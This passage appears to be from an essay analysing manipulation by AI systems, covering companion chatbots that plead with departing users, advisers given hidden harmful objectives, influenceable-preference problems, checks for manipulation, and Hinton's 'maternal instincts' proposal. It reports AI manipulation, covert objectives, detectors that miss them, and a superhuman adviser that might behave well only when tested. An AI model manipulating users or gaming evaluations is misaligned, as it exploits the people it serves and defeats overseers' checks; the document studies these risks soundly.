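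| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 4.1% |

The most effective reply caused the fewest negative reactions. As with dark patterns, a company that waited for complaints would mostly hear about its clumsier tactics.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the promise to say one more thing, and anger led people to send a few extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people carried on. Three-quarters of the sample repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) offers an explanation for this politeness. Generative AI invites people to experience its output as though a person had produced it, even when they don't believe that the system understands anything.

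In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made the chatbot seem more manipulative and made participants more inclined to stop using the app, criticize it to others and think its maker could be legally liable. Needy and coercive language drew the strongest negative reactions. People therefore see a chatbot's words as potentially manipulative, and they object to some tactics more than others.

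De Freitas and colleagues' own criticism combines the interest principle and the reasons principle. The first applies because the apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and purchases, so their makers gain when a user stays longer than she meant to. The second applies because the replies exploit her emotions as she says goodbye. A friend who says "You're leaving already?" may really be disappointed, and his disappointment gives her some reason to stay. In the experiment, the researchers had chosen the chatbot's line before the conversation began, so the line did not reflect anything that had happened between the chatbot and the user.

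### When the persuader may have no intentions

It is unclear whether anyone meant the apps to respond this way. A designer may have asked for clingy replies, or training may have rewarded replies that kept people talking. The chatbot may have copied fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. In the last case, perhaps nobody intended the effect, and many definitions of manipulation require intent.

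Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, took up this problem before most of today's companion apps were widely used. They separated four features that a definition might include:

- **Incentive:** the behavior would increase the system's reward in training. If training rewards a companion for time spent in the app, it has an incentive to make goodbyes difficult.
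- **Intent:** people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves some objective. This makes no claim about whether it has a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A system can have an incentive that it never acts on, for instance because it has had too little training to discover the behavior. A definition that leaves out intent would count accidents, such as a harmful reply that a system tries once at random. But a definition that includes intent is hard to apply, because researchers do not agree on how to measure intent in an AI system.

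Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to test whether a system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. Developers could retrain an AI companion with simulated users who leave sooner when it pleads with them. If it stopped pleading, that would suggest it had been pleading to keep people talking. If it continued, it might only be imitating romantic novels. The friend who watches the mother at the playground uses a similar test.

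Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The companion apps are a problem for this view. A user who types "You can't stop me" knows what the chatbot is attempting and can still close the app, so "coerced" seems the wrong word. Yet participants objected most to the needy and coercive replies, in which the attempt at influence is barely hidden.

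Later work puts less weight on what goes on inside the system. Klenk argues that technologies can matter morally without having intentions, because they shape what people notice and how they are inclined to respond. For example, if a supermarket places its only exit beside the sweets, a parent can complain about the layout and ask the owner to change it, even though the building has no intentions.

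This moves the question of blame to the people in charge. Like a therapist who has read Truax, a company that has read the audit of goodbyes can no longer claim ignorance. If it keeps the chatbot's pleading because it is profitable, critics can accuse the company of manipulation without deciding whether the chatbot intends anything. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold designers responsible even for behavior the designers did not foresee. They point out that the law already varies on whether intent is required, since market manipulation must be intentional under United States law but not under United Kingdom law.

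### Revealing the aim

People readily attribute intentions to AI systems, whether or not the systems have them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI system for advice, and the researchers had given the system a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that named the system's tactics, highlighted the relevant wording and explained the system's goal. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the hidden objective than those of people who saw no such explanations. They also rated the system as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

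The disclosure principle predicts this result, since the influence mostly failed once people knew its method and aim. Telling people what an AI system is trying to do to them makes a large difference, whereas in the research on labels, telling them that an AI system wrote a message seems to make little. However, the interface described the system as manipulative, so participants' harsher ratings may partly reflect that description.

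Some existing rules cover only the first kind of disclosure. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's usage policies restrict the use of its models for disinformation and fake online engagement, and require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system. An adviser could meet that requirement by introducing itself as an AI system and still hide its objective.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, as Jaidka and Ahmed summarize it, by prohibiting purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behavior and impair their ability to make an informed decision. This is closer to the reasons principle, with some of the growth principle's concern for the target's judgment. But the word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again, because a company might argue that its chatbot learned to plead without anyone meaning it to. Neither rule, as they describe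 it, depends on how much more capable the AI system is than the person it influences.

### The same words from a person and a machine

None of these experiments gave people identical words from a human and an AI system and asked how manipulative each was. Smith and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with human canvassers without telling participants which was which, and participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. But the AI and the canvassers wrote different things, and the participants were not judging manipulation.

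A better comparison would show everyone the same conversation and change only who is said to be speaking. For example, readers might see the message "Please don't leave, I need you" attributed to either a lonely neighbor or a companion app. They might judge the app more harshly because they think its need is fake, or more leniently because they think it can't intend harm. They might also be judging the company behind the app, which has no counterpart in the neighbor's case. Researchers would therefore need to ask separately about the message, the speaker and whoever profits if the recipient stays.

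## Whether the principles extend to superhuman AI

Even the AI systems that out-persuaded debating champions failed to persuade about half of the people who had opposed a proposal. A superhuman AI would fail less often, and it might know in advance whom it could not persuade. These differences matter because people who judge parents, doctors and salesmen rely on several conditions that human persuaders nearly always meet.

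### Conditions that human persuaders meet

One condition is that the weaker party often catches up. By thirty, a woman has abilities much like her father's, and she can decide that he was right to frighten her away from the canal and wrong to make her feel guilty about leaving home. A man who takes advice from a superhuman AI will never catch up with it. Even after ten years he will be no better equipped to judge it, and it will have been influencing him all that time. People can sometimes judge manipulation without this condition. A woman with dementia won't catch up with her carer, but her daughter and the senior nurse can judge the carer for her.

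They can do this because they understand what the carer is doing. When the persuader is an expert, other experts can do the same, as Truax did when he noticed how Rogers responded to his clients. No human expert would match a superhuman AI's skill, but some checks don't require it. An auditor can find out who pays for the system, whether its statements are true and how many of its users buy something, as Strahilevitz's inspector can count screens.

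People also assume that a persuader can predict the target only roughly, which is true of AI systems for now. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain talked to an AI system about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the system had a hidden aim. Language models' predictions of how far each person's beliefs had moved correlated with the real changes at only about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. A superhuman AI would predict much better, so nobody can count on this limit lasting.

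Another condition is that observers can identify the target's interests without referring to the influence. The widow wanted to keep her savings before the con artist came, so it is clear what he took from her. With a superhuman AI, this condition would still hold for basic interests, such as staying alive and avoiding pain. It fails when the influence helps create the preference. A girl who takes up the violin because her mother loves it may come to love it too, and nobody can say what she would otherwise have wanted. Her teachers, friends and grandparents also influence her, which limits her mother's effect. Other people might limit an AI companion's effect less if its user talked to it more than to anyone else.

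Finally, people share motives with human persuaders, so they can recognize vanity or fear in a mother because they have felt both. An AI system's tactics can look familiar even if its motives are not. A neighbor who begs a visitor to stay is probably lonely, but the visitor could infer little about why a machine produced the same words. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on human writing may reproduce its manipulative strategies without anyone telling them to. Klenk asks whether concepts once reserved for persons, such as manipulation and deception, apply to AI systems whose influence no identifiable human intended.

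### An adviser with three truthful explanations

All the numbers in this example are invented. A 68-year-old man has a slow-growing prostate cancer, and he can have surgery or have doctors monitor it. Over ten years, the cancer kills 3 in 100 men who choose monitoring and 1 in 100 who choose surgery. Surgery leaves 15 in 100 with lasting urine leakage, which monitoring does not cause. He asks an AI adviser to explain the choice. The adviser has three explanations that all contain these facts, and it predicts how men like him will respond to each.

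| Explanation | Would accept surgery | Could then state the risks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a description of living with leakage | 30% | 50% |
| Sets out both risks for both options, per 100 men | 55% | 85% |
| Opens with "Surgery cuts your risk of dying from this cancer by two-thirds" | 80% | 45% |

The adviser must pick one explanation. Giving the man all three wouldn't solve the problem, because the adviser would still have to put one first and could predict the effect of each order. Refusing to explain anything would also affect his decision, because he would then rely on what his brother-in-law had told him. At least half of such men would accept surgery after the third explanation but not after the first, so for them the adviser's choice of words can determine whether they have an operation.

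Under the interest principle, the adviser should pick whichever explanation leads to the better result for the patient. That may be the third if he has always said he would put up with anything to see his granddaughter grow up, or the first if he dreads leakage more than a small risk of death. The adviser's purpose matters too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because his vital signs suggest a health risk. The prompt may serve him, but it may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to satisfy his insurer. Likewise, an adviser should not choose the third explanation in order to earn the hospital money from an operation.

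But many men have never weighed a small chance of dying against a larger chance of leakage, and the explanation they hear will help form their opinion. We can't use the interest principle to choose an explanation for them if men tend to be glad they heard whichever one they got.

The answer is clearer under the disclosure principle. The adviser could tell him, "I could have explained this in ways that lead more or fewer men to accept, and I chose the explanation most men understand," but it could hardly admit to choosing the third explanation because 80% of men accept after hearing it. Under the authority principle, much depends on what he asked for. He wanted an explanation, so he has not agreed to be pushed in either direction. If he had said, "I always dither, so steer me toward whatever you think best," the adviser would have more freedom.

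The explanations give the same facts, so the reasons principle can't separate them on that basis, but the last column of the table helps. If most men can't state the risks after the third explanation, it probably isn't persuading them through the risks. The growth principle also favors the side-by-side explanation, because a man who learns to ask "Out of how many?" can ask it again when he reads a vitamin advertisement.

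The side-by-side explanation does well because men understand it, not because 55% is the middle figure. If the adviser dropped the first explanation and added one that 95% of men accept, the third explanation would become the middle one, but men wouldn't understand it any better.

The principles don't settle which of two equally clear explanations to use. Suppose the adviser has two versions of the side-by-side explanation that men understand equally well, but 50% accept surgery after one and 60% after the other. It could choose between them at random, so that its choice would serve no aim. This would not help if whoever wrote them had already tilted both toward surgery.

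A surgeon faces much the same problem when he has to state either the survival rate or the death rate first. People can still say that he should not choose the order to get the patient to agree. But he knows only how patients tend to respond, so he can't tell whether the order will sway this one. A superhuman adviser might be able to tell, and then in choosing its words it would also be choosing what the person decides.

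Scale is another difference. Surgeons' habits differ, so their effects may partly cancel out across a country. But if a million men used the same adviser, changing from the second explanation to the third would lead to 250,000 more operations.

### The case that the principles fail

Armstrong, who came up with the example of the billionaire and his valet, doubts that anyone can fully separate manipulation from explanation. An honest AI system that explains something to a less intelligent person will simplify, leave things out, stress what helps and play down what confuses. A skilled manipulator does the same, and may also say only true things. Armstrong suggests that the only difference may be whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. But understanding is hard to measure, and developers who reward an AI system for producing it are rewarding the system for trying to put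 the person in a particular state of mind.

One reader replied that a teacher would then be manipulating her students, although teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schools as indoctrination, so people have to use some of their own values to tell teaching from indoctrination. He thinks people can define explanation, but he isn't confident they can define explanation without manipulation.

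Another reader argued that better understanding is not enough to rule out manipulation. A medical version of his example has these steps:

1. A patient believes that treatment A will give her 12 good months and treatment B 24.
2. In fact, A will give her 6 months and B 8, so she prefers the right treatment even though both estimates are too high.
3. Her doctor shows her excellent evidence about B and says nothing about A.
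4. She now believes, correctly, that B will give her 8 months, and still believes that A will give her 12.
5. She switches to A and loses two months.

If the doctor did it on purpose, he manipulated her, even though he told her only the truth and her beliefs are more accurate than before.

Observers might try to avoid these problems by asking whether the AI system changed what the person ultimately wants. The AI alignment researcher Max Harms proposed a measure of this kind while trying to define corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system leaves people able to correct it. His formula multiplies two quantities:

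*corrigibility = increase in the person's power × similarity of the person's values with and without the AI system's actions*

The similarity ranges from 1, when the system's behavior makes no difference to the person's likely values, to 0, when the person's likely values with and without that behavior have nothing in common. A system that halved the similarity would halve its score, however much power it gave the person.

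Harms offered this only as a stopgap, because it treats good and bad changes alike. It would discourage an AI system from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, since the conversation might change her values in ways she would welcome. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant ultimate values, not plans, so an AI system could still tell someone that a shop is closed. That reply doesn't cover every case, since a man who learns how farmers keep pigs may lose his desire for bacon altogether.

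The comparison also gives strange results when someone else would have influenced the person. Suppose a sect would have recruited a lonely student if the AI system had done nothing. If the system protects her, it loses points because her values differ from what they would have been. Harms suggested comparing her values over a short period only, which would probably help in this case. He later discarded the whole formula because of a separate mistake in how it measured power.

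The target's later approval is an even less reliable baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and he rates the first dose of conspiracy material at −100. Once it has changed him, he rates each further dose at +100. A system that adds up his ratings at the time comes out ahead after the third dose:

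−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

A system that counts only Bob's final opinion will start influencing him at once, because the influence produces his approval. Relying on his first opinion is less safe than it seems, because if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacted with him, it would try to keep him one even if he later changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose opinion should count. Each could either allow bad influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious rule, the system can act only if no version of the person that its actions could produce would have preferred it to do nothing. That rule would never let the system act in Bob's case.

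Disclosure has a similar weakness, because a persuader can choose what to disclose for its effect. A car salesman, for example, may say "I shouldn't really tell you this" to win a buyer's trust. A superhuman adviser could predict whether admitting its influence would make the man with cancer trust it more. The admission would then be a fourth explanation with its own acceptance rate. Someone else could reduce this problem by writing the disclosure in advance and requiring every adviser to use it, as governments do with warnings on cigarette packets.

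The best reply to these arguments is that they set the wrong standard. Carroll and colleagues looked for a rule that would identify the best action whenever preferences can change, but the five principles only have to identify some influences as wrong. Almost anyone can object to what happened to Bob without such a rule. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory. Armstrong also accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, even if there is no sharp boundary between them.

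This reply works better for extreme cases than for the adviser. People learned to help one another acceptably while dealing with other people, who were poor at prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers already disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation by AI from legitimate influence, although present systems are far from superhuman.

### The case that they extend

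If outcomes are a poor guide, observers can judge the process instead. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by how it works. An inspector using their definition would examine how the adviser chose its explanation, without first deciding whether the man should have surgery. Developers could also withhold acceptance rates from the adviser and train it only on how well patients understood the risks.

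However, inspecting only how the adviser reaches its advice may not be enough. Suppose a hospital chain tests ten advisers that have never seen an acceptance rate, and keeps the one whose patients have the most operations. That adviser isn't aiming at surgery, but the chain chose it because it leads to surgery. An inspector would therefore also have to examine how the chain chose the adviser.

Another remedy is to limit which changes in people's beliefs an AI system may aim for. The adviser could try to make the man understand both risks but could not try to make him accept, just as the woman explains compound interest without minding whether her brother borrows. Armstrong's looser proposal is to ban the most manipulative practices and give AI systems values close to people's, so that they have less reason to manipulate anyone.

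In a discussion of Harms's work, one commenter proposed that each request should allow an ordinary amount of influence. For example, a woman who asks for a philosophy lesson expects it to change her mind about something, but not to make her leave her husband. If the AI system foresaw an unusually large effect on her values, it would prefer to teach the lesson another way or ask her first. Harms liked the idea but worried that a system paid by a propagandist might use up the allowance on the propagandist's behalf.

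The most serious difficulty is that beliefs and wants are closely connected, as Byrnes argues. An adviser allowed to aim only at understanding could notice that the man is terrified of death and focus on helping him understand that risk especially well. It might also teach him to pass the test of understanding without grasping what the numbers mean. The rule would have to cover how evenly the adviser explains things, and somebody would have to decide what counts as even.

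Consent obtained beforehand avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what the person thinks afterwards. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible changes in preferences from manipulation, and emphasize that people have preferences about how their preferences change. A man may wish he wanted to exercise but still not want an AI system to instill that desire by whatever method works. He might accept reminders and encouragement but not attempts to frighten him. His consent should therefore name the methods, and someone other than the AI system should ask for it before the system can influence his answer.

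It is hard to know how long such consent should last. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules a competent adult, but if it agrees at once, her earlier instruction was pointless. A delay might help, so that a change of mind in the evening takes effect the next morning. That would protect her from a passing craving, but not if the assistant had gradually changed her mind by reassuring her about her diet for six months.

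Other AI systems could replace the human experts who can no longer keep up. A second system might find a false statement or a missing fact and show it to the patient, who could look it up himself. Smith and colleagues similarly designed their interface to expose manipulative tactics in language models.

Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods that use AI to detect manipulation or rate persuasion, and the results did not track how much people's beliefs had changed. They also cite an experiment in which a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. A checker that looks for flattery and false urgency could therefore approve a calm, friendly adviser that earns a secret commission.

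A better check might compare what the adviser recommends under different incentives. The checker could present the same patient's case twice, once with a hospital that profits from surgery and once with a hospital that profits from monitoring. If the recommended treatment changed with the hospital's source of profit, the checker would have found a problem without recognizing any particular tactic. But a superhuman adviser might realize it was being tested and behave well only during the test. Two systems trained on similar material could also miss the same faults, and a patient who can't judge one superhuman AI may not know which to believe when two disagree.

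### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize, has instead proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". In a speech at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he argued that intelligent AI systems will try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people can't expect to remain safe by dominating them. The only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He expects most such AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

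Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reports that, at the same conference, Hinton asked the audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them. An adult in that job could get the children to agree to almost anything by promising them sweets. Hinton's point is that the children would be safer if the adult cared about them.

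Hinton's proposal mainly addresses survival and helps less with manipulation. A caring adviser might choose the third explanation because it wants the man with cancer to live. Parents who love their children also lie to them and make them feel guilty, as the surveys of parents found. The mother who frightened her twelve-year-old son into waiting for her at the road loved him too. Maternal care could satisfy the interest principle but violate the other four.

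A baby's control over its mother is also very limited. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. She responds to its needs but makes nearly every decision. Most adults would want an AI system to leave them more control than that, including the right to make decisions it considers foolish.

The comparison with parents is also weak because children grow up. People allow parents so much influence partly because it is temporary and prepares the child to manage without them. A mother who still chose her forty-year-old son's clothes and friends would seem controlling to most people, however kind she was. If a superhuman AI remained far more capable than people, its users could spend their whole lives in the position of small children.

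*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that a machine must be a child, with people as its parents, before it can be a mother. People usually learn from a parent that another person's trouble matters, and a machine would have to learn this too. The paper adds that an upbringing should leave the child with something that lasts after the parent is gone, and that the machine may eventually know more than the people who raised it.

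A daughter who helps her elderly father may therefore be a better model than a mother with a baby. The father has had decades to form his own values, so she can ask him what he wants or remember what he used to say. If he is still competent, she has to accept his decision to keep the house with the steep stairs. The valet is in a similar position with the billionaire, and affection wouldn't entitle the valet to rearrange the photographs.

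Even this comparison assumes supervision that a superhuman AI might escape. A daughter answers to her brothers, her neighbors and her father's doctor, who can understand most of what she does. She is also unlikely to work for a company that earns money whenever her father takes her advice. A company that built a motherly AI would decide what it did with its users' trust, and would have a reason to keep them dependent on it longer than a good parent would want.
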